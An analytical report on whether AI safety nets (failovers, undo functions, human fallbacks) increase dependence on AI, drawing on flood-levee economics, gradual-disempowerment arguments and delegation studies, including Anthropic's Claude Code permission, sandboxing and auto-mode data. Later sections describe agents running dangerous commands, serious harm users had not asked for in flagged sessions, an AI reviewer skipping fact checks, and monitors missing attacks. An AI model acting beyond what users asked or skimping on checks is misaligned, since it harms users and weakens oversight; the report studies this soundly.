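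Narayanan and Kapoor use something like the levee argument against a different protection, keeping powerful AI in a few hands. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that if governments rely mainly on this restriction, people will neglect other defences, and the damage will be greater "when the dam eventually breaks". They think resilience avoids this problem because it spreads defences across society instead of relying on a single barrier.

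That answer suits some fallbacks better than others. Trained staff in a thousand hospitals are a defence spread across society, whereas a failover that sends them all to the same second provider is more like a single dam, because every hospital then depends on that provider.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) group resilience measures by whether they help to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. They list keeping humans involved as a way to absorb shocks, because people can maintain critical functions when an AI system fails. But they report that there is little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work for AI. One of their examples from outside AI shows how a fallback can fail when something it depends on fails. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were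 still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

Organisations may also build too little resilience. Bengio and colleagues note that its benefits are spread too widely for any one organisation to have enough reason to pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that building it requires many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly, so restricting a few AI companies can look easier.

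### Practising without the AI

If people regularly used a human fallback, they could rely on AI without losing the ability to do the work themselves. In the strictest version of this idea, an organisation should prove its people can run a system without AI before it lets AI run the system. A hospital that wants AI to schedule its appointments and operations might have to show that staff can do the scheduling by hand for 72 hours, in a busy week, with an acceptable number of errors.

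Such a test has to settle things that a written plan can leave vague:

- what sort of failure makes the hospital switch the AI off
- which member of staff on duty can make that decision without asking anyone
- how long the staff may take to get the schedule under control
- what the hospital checks before it gives the work back to the AI

Repeating the test would give staff practice and show managers when staff skills had declined. After a real failure, the AI could be limited to suggestions at first while staff kept scheduling by hand, which would give them more practice. This argument depends heavily on how well practice preserves skill, and the evidence on that comes mostly from aviation and medicine.

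Practice preserves skill, but it doesn't replace people who have left. Even if regular drills brought the agency's eight remaining translators back to full speed, the group could translate only 16,000 words a day, or 11% of the agency's work. A human fallback therefore needs either enough staff to do all the work or a decision about which work to drop.

Managers would also be tempted to shorten the drills, move them to quiet days or skip them, as the law of stretched systems implies. Supporters can reply that this is a reason to make drills compulsory, as regulators do with pilots' training. Even a compulsory drill, if announced in advance, is easier to handle than an unexpected outage.

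### When extra exposure does harm

Economists have a way to tell whether extra exposure is a benefit or a harm. After Hurricane Katrina, Kousky, Luttmer and Zeckhauser (2006), in *Private investment and government protection*, modelled how investors respond to levees and other protection. If *p* is the chance that property survives and *K* is the amount that investors put at risk, their expected profit is

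*f*(*K*) − (1 − *p*)*K*

Here *f*(*K*) is what the investment would earn, after normal costs, if it were perfectly safe, and (1 − *p*)*K* is the expected loss. Investors put in more money until the next dollar would earn just enough to cover its expected loss. A firm that normally wants a 15% return will want 20% in a place with a 5% chance of losing everything. If a levee cuts that chance to 1%, the firm will accept 16%, so it will go ahead with an 18% project that it would have turned down without the levee.

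Kousky and colleagues measure the benefit to society as the same profit minus the cost of the levee, *c*(*p*). In their basic model, that cost doesn't depend on how much people build, so investors who pay for their own losses choose the amount of building that is best for society, given the levee. The extra building is then a gain, even though it makes the worst flood more expensive.

The loop between property and protection can also lead cautious planners to provide too little protection. In one example from Kousky and colleagues, planners who add protection a little at a time would stop when property has about a 77% chance of surviving. Society would do better at about 98%, with roughly eight times as much investment. By analogy, a mediocre AI fallback might not be worth its cost, while a very good one, with far more delegation, would be.

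These results assume that investors bear their own losses and judge the danger correctly. The basic model also covers only one period, so nobody in it needs to reverse a decision. Extra exposure can do harm when any of these assumptions fails.

Suppose a hospital has an AI scheduling system with a failover and is considering cutting its manual scheduling staff from six to two, which would save $200,000 a year. There is a 5% chance each year that both systems go down for several days. With only two schedulers, the hospital would lose $3m in such an outage, so the expected cost of the cut is $150,000 a year. If that is the whole cost, the cut saves a net $50,000 a year, and the hospital is right to rely more on AI.

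**Others bear part of the loss.** *Sea level rise and the social cost of flood insurance subsidies* (Iverson and Jaakkola, 2018) found, in a model fitted to Tampa Bay, that subsidised insurance caused excessive building near the coast and large social costs. An outage at the hospital might do another $3m of harm to patients who wait longer for treatment and to nearby hospitals that take them in. The full expected cost is then $300,000 a year, more than the cut saves, but the hospital counts only half of it. Making the hospital pay for the harm to others would correct this, though the harm from delayed treatment is hard to trace and price.

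**Users misjudge the residual risk.** When Wal-Mart agreed to open a store on a floodplain in Chesterfield Valley, Missouri, other businesses followed. One owner gave "Wal-Mart" as his reason for not being worried. A hospital might similarly cut its schedulers because a larger hospital has done so, or because it assumes its two AI providers will never fail together. If the true chance of a long outage is 10%, the expected cost is again $300,000 a year, even with no harm to anyone else. Better information would help, but Kousky and colleagues point out that people tend to treat small probabilities alike, even when one is ten times another.

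**The choice cannot be reversed quickly.** People can leave a floodplain quickly if its protection weakens, but buildings stay until they wear out. Suppose the hospital was right about the 5%, but the chance rises to 10% a few years later because both providers have moved to the same data centre. The cut now loses $100,000 a year. The hospital would lose little if it could rehire its schedulers at once, but if nobody left knows how to schedule by hand, it will keep losing money until it has rebuilt the team. A hospital that foresaw this would want a larger saving before it made the cut.

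People who worry about the levee effect can argue that all three problems are likely with AI, since patients bear much of the harm, a failover hides the risk and skills fade. Defenders of fallbacks can answer that the hospital should keep the failover and correct its staffing decision. If it ran one clinic's schedule by hand every week, it would learn how long switching to manual scheduling takes and keep a few people who could train others. But the hospital would still have no financial reason to count the harm to patients, so an outside body would probably have to require this weekly exercise.

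## The case that dependence grows for other reasons

A hospital might replace four of its six schedulers with an AI system even if it has no backup for when the system fails. The system may cost far less than the four salaries, and a rival hospital that has already made the change can spend the savings on nurses. If hospitals and other organizations make such decisions mainly because of cost and competition, people will come to depend on AI whether or not anyone builds backups.

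*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many ordinary decisions to replace people with AI could permanently deprive people of influence over the economy, culture and the state. This could happen without an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in AI ability, because firms, governments and individuals each have their own reasons to replace people. If the paper is right, the levee comparison is mistaken about both the cause of dependence and the harm it does.

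### Why firms and governments might replace people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people fairly well today partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because institutions cannot run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour, so firms need people both as customers and as workers. If AI did most of the work, firms would need fewer workers, and because people would earn less, they would also matter less as customers.

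Competition pushes firms to depend more on AI, because a firm that has people check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. Firms can also add AI more easily than experts, since training an expert takes years and running another copy of an AI system takes only computing power. Regulation gives firms a further reason to use AI, because employers must pay social security contributions and meet minimum wage and safety rules for their staff but have few such obligations for AI.

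Expecting AI to take over a task can have the same effect before the AI is good enough to use. Firms stop training people for the task and workers stop learning it, so fewer people can do the work when the AI arrives. The translation agency could lose most of its translators this way without paying for a second AI provider. Someone who only counted the remaining translators could not tell this apart from the levee effect.

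AI's attraction in culture is more personal, because it can offer patience and affection that people struggle to get from one another. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, it also becomes harder to take part in culture without it. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that AI could help harmful ideologies survive. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one that had few human followers left.

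Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." A government that collected most of its taxes from AI companies and used AI for policing would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Rivalry with other states and the lower cost of automated administration would both push governments toward relying on AI in this way. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and answer less to their citizens. The comparison supports a tendency with exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

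People might try to use one institution to correct another, for example by having the state tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But they would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Similarly, a levee can protect one town by pushing water towards the next.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and history and do not measure how strong any of these pressures is. The share of US output that goes to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century, through many waves of automation. They respond to this record by arguing that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complex ones, whereas AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work. Their case therefore depends heavily on a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

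### Harm without a failure

Gradual disempowerment would do its harm while AI systems worked as intended, whereas a levee town suffers its worst losses when the levee fails. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may be richer than ever, but they have little say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies such dangers as systemic risks, which can arise even if no single AI system behaves badly.

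The hospital could suffer either kind of harm:

| | Harm at failure | Harm in normal working |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Both AI systems go down and two schedulers cannot cope | The AI decides which patients go first, and nobody on the staff can question its choices |
| How people notice | The hospital cancels operations | They may not notice |
| What a failover does | Makes the harm rarer | Keeps the AI running, so the harm continues |

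An undo function could help slightly more than a failover, since staff could reverse a particular decision. But someone would first have to notice that the decision was wrong, which takes judgement that staff may have lost.

Institutions and AI systems can also depend on people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models what happens when this dependence ends, and proves that the gains from trading with humans then fall to zero. It compares this to a case in biology. Most complex cells need mitochondria for energy, but the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring a chemical pathway that made it unnecessary.

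This is a reason to treat the three fallbacks differently. A failover makes people slightly less necessary, while a human fallback keeps some of them necessary. But schedulers the hospital needs only one day a year would have little bargaining power the rest of the year.

Competition would probably erode the human fallback first. A failover can pay for itself, but a hospital that makes its staff practise scheduling by hand bears a cost its rivals can avoid. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that the more value is lost to a limit on AI, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

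### Protection can remove a brake

Defenders of the levee comparison can reply that people also build on floodplains for other reasons, such as the trade that drew them to WetTown's river. The levee effect requires only that levees lead to some building that would not have happened otherwise, as Georgic and Klaiber found that they did in the United States. The AI equivalent of this extra building is the work that firms would like to delegate but hold back because they fear failures.

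Suppose the translation agency pays a translator $200 for a day's work, and an AI system can do the same work for $20. Outages cost the agency an average of $10 a day on marketing copy, which can usually wait, and $250 a day on court documents, which cannot. A failover costs $2 a day and makes outages ten times rarer.

| Work | Translator | AI without a failover | AI with a failover |
|---|---|---|---|
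| Marketing copy | $200 | $30 | $23 |
| Court documents | $200 | $270 | $47 |

The agency gives the marketing copy to the AI whether or not it has a failover, because the AI is so much cheaper. Without a failover, it keeps a translator on the court documents, and would do so even if the AI were free. Once it has a failover, it gives the court documents to the AI too, because of the lower price.

The argument from cost is therefore strongest for work where failures do little damage. Work where failures do serious damage may be a small share of the total, but it includes much of what hospitals, courts and power companies do, and losing the ability to work without AI could matter most there.

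Competition can weaken this brake even without a failover. A rival agency that gives its court documents to an unprotected AI will spend only $20 a day until its first bad outage. If that outage comes late enough, the rival could drive the more careful agency out of business first.

Outages may also limit dependence after a firm has delegated the work. Managers learn from each outage which tasks their staff can no longer do by hand. Customers may also turn to businesses that still employ people, which helps those businesses survive. A good failover would prevent both effects. This argument rests on an analogy with the town whose residents remember its floods, but researchers could test it by checking whether more businesses that work without AI survive where AI services fail more often.

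### What people delegate while the AI works

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The study treats people as disempowered in a given situation to the extent that they hold false beliefs about it, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They had Claude models screen the conversations and rate the relevant ones from none to severe. On a test set, over 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a loose standard on a four-level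 scale.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

In the last group, for example, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. The true rates may be higher, because people who regret following an AI's advice don't always return to say so. These problems are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort users' beliefs.

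The potential for disempowerment was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Programmers could still depend heavily on AI, because Sharma and colleagues don't count a lost skill as disempowerment unless people need it to understand the world or act on their values. By their definition, someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars isn't disempowered. A programmer who could no longer write code without AI might not be either.

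Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to conversations in general. This fits the claim that harm can occur while a service works well and pleases its users. It also suggests that companies competing for users' approval may have little reason to prevent the harm. Such conversations appeared to become more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

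The study offers a reason to doubt that interruptions reduce dependence. In one group of conversations with severe reliance, users asked Claude about almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. They worried about message limits and losing their conversations, and they kept coming back after saying they would act independently. The prospect of losing access exposed their dependence but did not end it. Many of these users were in distress, however, so a firm that loses its AI for a day may respond quite differently.

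Experts disagree about how much overreliance matters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks in three rounds, showing them one another's answers between rounds. "Overreliance and unsafe use" came eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them, but only 20th when those with relevant expertise rated each risk's severity over the next five years. The top of the severity scale included more than a million deaths or $100bn in losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it may be easier to imagine security threats reaching such thresholds than gradual social change doing so.

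Competition ranked much higher. The experts put the chance that "competitive dynamics" would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6%, and no other risk had a higher average severity. But Saeri and colleagues defined this risk as a race between AI developers or states, so the result is weak evidence about whether competition drives hospitals and translation agencies to use AI.

Some of the experts' written comments support Kulveit and colleagues. One expert wrote that "unlike technical failures, overreliance evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". Another thought that firms using AI have incentives to ignore methods that would reduce overreliance. But one comment, closer to the levee argument, was that because AI is nearly accurate, people gradually stop being suspicious and trust it with everything, even though it can still make very large errors.

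Surveys of why firms adopt AI can settle only part of the disagreement. A manager might truthfully answer that the AI was cheaper and never mention the failover that made it safe enough to use for court documents, just as someone who buys a house behind a levee might mention the price and not the levee. Asking firms what they have chosen *not* to delegate, and why, would be more useful. A failover would lead firms that fear outages to delegate more, and an undo function might do the same for firms that worry about mistakes, but neither would make much difference where the law or customers require a person.

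### Whether people would let it happen

Some critics of the gradual disempowerment argument doubt that people would give up so much influence without resisting. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out how people notice what is happening and resist. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America fought for rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ by region. The European Union, for example, may cope better with lost jobs because it protects workers more strongly.

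This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth decline everywhere, but resistance doesn't always last. Jedlička grants that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose incomes depend on AI and who would defend it. They would resemble property owners behind a levee who want it raised. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could help governments predict and stop unrest. Laws could reserve some decisions for people, but *Human-AI Mutualism* points out that if an AI enforces those laws, people depend on how much that AI cares about them.

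*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, questions whether humans were ever in control and argues that a single person has almost no bargaining power against an organised society, with or without AI. That may be true of one person, but Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with workers and taxpayers as a group, whom firms and states have needed even when they could ignore any individual. The post also predicts that AI will be fairly decentralised because people can copy models cheaply. Wide ownership would make it harder for a few firms to control everything, but many competing owners might replace workers just as quickly as a few would.

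Handing decisions to AI could also improve them. The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, might decide better. It also asks why people couldn't deal with problems as they emerged.

In the discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one reply on behalf of Kulveit and colleagues is that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might not solve problems that require cooperation. Countries in an arms race could each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to agree, because better diplomats might also find cleverer ways to commit to threats. The reply is tentative, because the answer depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent, and nobody has yet seen that happen.

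Dependence also need not lead to disempowerment. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals and the rules. To be permanently disempowered, they would have to lose both their influence and every realistic way of getting it back. A human fallback could therefore be important for preventing permanent disempowerment even if it did not slow delegation. For example, voters might demand limits on AI in hospitals, but a government would struggle to impose them if no hospital could schedule an operation without AI.

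## Whether a safety net changes how much people delegate

The translation agency delegated its court documents once it had a failover, but only because the invented costs made that the cheaper choice. Real people might ignore a failover, or respond to it far more than the costs justify. In several experiments, researchers gave some people a safeguard and others none, then measured how much each group relied on an algorithm. None tested a failover, and the best-known experiment is older than today's chatbots.

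### Being able to change the result

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for a way to get people to use good algorithms that they know are imperfect. In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory used nine facts about each of a set of real high school students to estimate how the students had ranked on a standardised maths test, and earned more for accuracy. Most first had to choose between their own estimates and those of a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its estimates unchanged, but 76% did when they could adjust each estimate by up to 10 percentiles.

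A second study, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could adjust the model's estimates. Of those who could change nothing, 47% chose to use the model. The share rose to 71% among those who could move each estimate by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. Yet even perfect adjustments within the 2-percentile limit would have removed only about 11% of the model's average error.

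People therefore responded to having some control, but hardly to how much protection it gave them. Weak protections are also the easiest to offset, under the rule from the levee example. An undo function that reverses only a few of an agent's actions might encourage almost as much delegation as one that reverses nearly all of them, though this is a guess based on a forecasting task.

Relying more on the model helped these people because it forecast better than most of them did. Those who could adjust it made smaller errors and earned more. In a third study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had been free to modify the model's predictions were more likely to choose an algorithm for their next set of forecasts. The effect can therefore outlast the first decision, at least within a single session.

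Adjusting a forecast before it counts is only roughly like undoing an agent's action. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied a closer case, in which 20 students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, for five everyday tasks. The students let it act freely when it was giving advice or when little was at stake, but wanted to confirm any irreversible action that other people would see. They also regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even when they rated the result a success.

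If people hold back from delegating because they can't reverse the result, an undo function should lead them to delegate more. But the tasks also differed in privacy and in how much was at stake, and the researchers did not compare students who had an undo function with students who didn't.

When people can choose how to delegate, many prefer to keep some control. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), people rejected the AI's help in 29% of 392 trials, accepted it but verified the result in 59%, and delegated fully in 12%. Even when they trusted the AI highly, they rejected or verified its work 79% of the time. Everyone had the option to verify, so we don't know what the people who used it would have done without it. The option greatly increased delegation if they would otherwise have rejected the AI's help, but made them more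 careful if they would otherwise have delegated fully.

### Keeping a person in the loop

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave the same forecasting task to 292 people, many of them students in Zurich. Participants chose between a statistical model's estimates and another person's, and the researchers had selected the two sets to be nearly identical. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, and chose the model 66% of the time. The other group could change the estimate before submitting it, and chose the model 7 percentage points more often.

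This effect is much smaller than the one Dietvorst and colleagues found, but the participants also faced a different choice. People in Zurich chose between a machine and another person, so the result shows which source they preferred, not how much of their own work they would hand over.

Letting people change the model's estimates also made the final estimates slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. People changed 60% of the badly wrong estimates and 64% of the others, and they changed the badly wrong ones by less. They received no feedback, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes. More people chose the model when they could adjust its estimates, but the extra error came from their adjustments and not from that increase, so this isn't risk compensation.

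Wrong advice can also sway the person who is supposed to catch it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system, which gave its advice either before or after they had judged for themselves. Incorrect advice affected their judgements. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests that people rely on an AI less when they must decide before seeing its recommendation.

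These results matter for policy because human oversight has become central to efforts to regulate how governments use algorithms, according to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022). If a benefits agency were willing to adopt an algorithm only because an official could overrule it, and the official rarely noticed its worst errors, the agency would be like a town behind a levee that is lower than it looks. The experiments make this plausible, but they studied individuals making forecasts and judgements, not agencies deciding what to adopt.

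Some kinds of oversight reduce reliance on AI. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) told some participants that a member of the research team would review how they used AI recommendations. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, these participants switched to its answer 6.9 percentage points less often than the others, who switched 79% of the time. They also got fewer answers right, because the AI's recommendations were good. The reviewer was watching the participants, not the AI, so the review didn't protect them from the AI's mistakes and may have given them a reason to be embarrassed about using it.

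All of these experiments concern people who check or adjust an AI's work. A human fallback has to be able to do the work without the AI, and someone who can approve a translated contract may not be able to translate one.

### Seeing fewer failures

A failover affects users mainly by hiding outages from them, not by letting anyone correct the AI. The nearest experimental evidence therefore concerns how people react to failures they can see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants saw an AI tool for generating diagrams make one, three or five errors, then bid to use it. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference.

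*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that participants were substantially more likely to delegate a decision to an AI when they believed more strongly that the AI would get it right. The link was weakest for questions about images, where people already delegated so much that there was little room for more. The researchers measured these beliefs and did not assign them, so other differences between people or questions may explain part of the link.

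Together, the two experiments give some support to the idea that a failover could increase delegation even if users never knew about it. But an outage differs from a bad diagram because users notice it at once and it gives them no reason to doubt the service's earlier work. Users might forgive outages more easily than errors, or resent them more because outages stop all work. The closest real case is still Google's Chubby service, which failed so rarely that teams came to rely on it too much.

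### When people stop checking

Automation researchers have long known that people can become complacent with a machine that usually works. *Trusting the Tool* summarises two kinds of error that follow: people may act on wrong advice, or they may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In principle, the remedy is to trust an aid as much as its reliability warrants.

It can be sensible to check less as errors become rarer, but the size of the reduction matters a great deal. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this in an AI reviewer that checked drafts written by another AI. The reviewer could look up any number of facts, and nine lookups covered every line. The researchers told it how common errors were. In 96% of 120 reviews it made either no lookups or all nine, switching from none to nine at a stated error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. When the true error rate was ten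 times the stated rate, it made about seven fewer lookups than when it was told the true rate.

The experiment is not direct evidence about people. But if a person behaved the same way, improving the AI could let more errors through. Suppose an AI makes errors in 5% of lines, and a reviewer checks every line and corrects every error. If the error rate falls to 2% and the reviewer stops checking, 2% of the lines will be wrong instead of none.

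Programmers often describe themselves as more careful than this. In a survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 50.9% of code reviewers said they examined AI-written changes more strictly than human ones. Only 15% said they would trust AI output if it passed its tests, while 52.6% said they would trust a human author's reasoning. In practice, they may be less careful than they say. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

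The largest test of whether people check an AI agent's actions comes from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer, and for most of its history it asked permission before each action that could change anything. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about.

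Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop fits older research, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to a security warning the more often they see it. The testers were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they would have to be much more careful at work for their refusals to provide good protection.

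Anthropic also ran an automated check on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. This allows a rough estimate of how much a second checker helps. The testers refused only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. If the testers and the automated check had tended to miss different things, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that got past it, rather than six.

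Adding a person to the automated check would therefore have raised detection by about half a percentage point. That assumes people would check as carefully as before, and Sagan's idea of social shirking suggests they might not. But someone who saw three requests a day instead of 100 might read all three. The study compared one person with one automated check, so it doesn't show whether two people would catch more than one.

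### What happened in coding tools

Coding agents have also produced the most detailed record of what people delegate at work. In September 2025, Anthropic added an undo function called checkpoints to its coding agent, Claude Code. The tool saves the state of the code before each change the agent makes, so the user can return to an earlier version. Anthropic told users in its announcement that checkpoints let them "pursue more ambitious and wide-scale tasks". Checkpoints covered the agent's edits to files but not the other commands it ran.

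Sandboxing followed a month later. It restricts the agent to certain files and network connections and lets it act freely within those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presented it as both safer and less intrusive, and Anthropic reported 84% fewer permission requests in its internal use.

Checkpoints are easy to see and use, so they meet at least some of Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation. Unlike most levees, they were advertised partly as a way to encourage the extra reliance, in this case more delegation. That advertising is not evidence that people did delegate more. Waghmare and Sufi also warn that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone, and that someone must also have checked that the recovery works.

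Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

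The published data don't establish that checkpoints caused the growth, because the series starts in late September 2025, when checkpoints had only just come out, and there is no earlier trend to compare it with. The number of users was also growing fast, and new users may have brought different work. Anthropic offers several other explanations, including users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks.

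Habits also changed with experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without asking | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by letting it run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is a reasonable interpretation, but an agent that never stops to ask also gives its user more occasions to interrupt. And people still using the tool after 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start than those who stopped after ten.

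The people in the right-hand column had given up a safeguard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble involving agents and files, and found that in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. These users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of permission requests in a session. According to Anthropic, by the summer of 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with all permission checks turned off.

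This supports the view that dependence grows for reasons other than a safety net. People delegated more because supervising was tedious, even though they had less protection than before.

### A safeguard that also saves effort

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which an automated check handles most approvals. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the feature in March 2026, noted that the old approval requests kept users from starting a large task and walking away. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans. Users had been approving 97% of requests, and the study of 1,053 testers suggested that many requests went unread.

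Anthropic reports that people delegated more with auto mode. Business customers who used it submitted about 25% more code changes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude worked nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10pm. It worked until 5am, and he found three finished changes in the morning. He said only auto mode made this possible.

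The same customers still limit what they delegate. The Nuro engineer goes back to approving the agent's comments on colleagues' code himself, and a manager at Garner Health does not let it send messages to people on his behalf. At Gusto, a software company, an engineer checks every step by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. Like the students who used OpenClaw, they delegate less when an action is hard to undo. The vendor chose which customers to interview, so their accounts are better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

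In the tester study, people let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, about an eighth as many. If users delegate 25% more work, and the added work is as risky as the rest, they cancel about 4% of that gain, by a rough calculation. To cancel all of it, the harm at stake would have to grow nearly eightfold. An agent that runs unwatched for seven hours could do more damage before anyone noticed, but there are no public figures on how much more.

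The comparison also depends on how much people were checking before. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. But someone who had turned off all checks gains protection and has little left to delegate. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that an automated check is better than constant requests. But he notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study, and he wants more independent confirmation of how well it resists instructions that attackers hide in what the agent reads.

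Anthropic's data on real sessions are consistent with the tester study. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, not rates of harm per task, but they show no sign that users delegated so much more in auto mode that they ended up worse off.

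None of this shows that people delegated more *because they felt safer*. Auto mode protects users and also spares them from answering requests, and either could explain the extra work. Some of the ninefold increase follows directly from removing the requests, since the same task with fewer stops has longer stretches between them. The customers who adopted auto mode early may also have already been the keenest users. The figures come from the company that sells the product, which designed safeguards and delegation to rise together, and there was no independent control group.

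People can also delegate more without yet being dependent. The Nuro engineer could presumably still do the agent's work himself, only more slowly. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, trusting an AI too much on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a lasting pattern of using AI in place of one's own judgement and learning. Each can occur without the other, though both can lead to a loss of skill.

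### An experiment that would settle it

A convincing test would give fallbacks to some organisations at random and follow them for at least a year. The participants could be teams that do similar work and already use AI, such as translation agencies or hospital scheduling offices. All of them would agree in advance that they might receive a backup without being told. The researchers would then divide them into four groups:

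| Group | What the team gets | What the team knows |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One AI provider, with frequent short outages | Nothing new |
| Silent failover | A second provider, so that outages are ten times rarer | Nothing new |
| Announced failover | The same second provider | Managers see it working and know its limits |
| Undo | One provider, with the same outages as the comparison group, and a way to reverse the AI's actions | Staff practise using it |

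Comparing the two failover groups would separate the effect of seeing fewer outages from the effect of knowing about the backup. The fallbacks must not save staff any effort in ordinary use, to avoid the problem with auto mode. The researchers would have to stage the outages, because real ones come too unevenly. They could simulate work with serious consequences, as in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), where an AI agent handled tasks such as currency transactions without moving real money.

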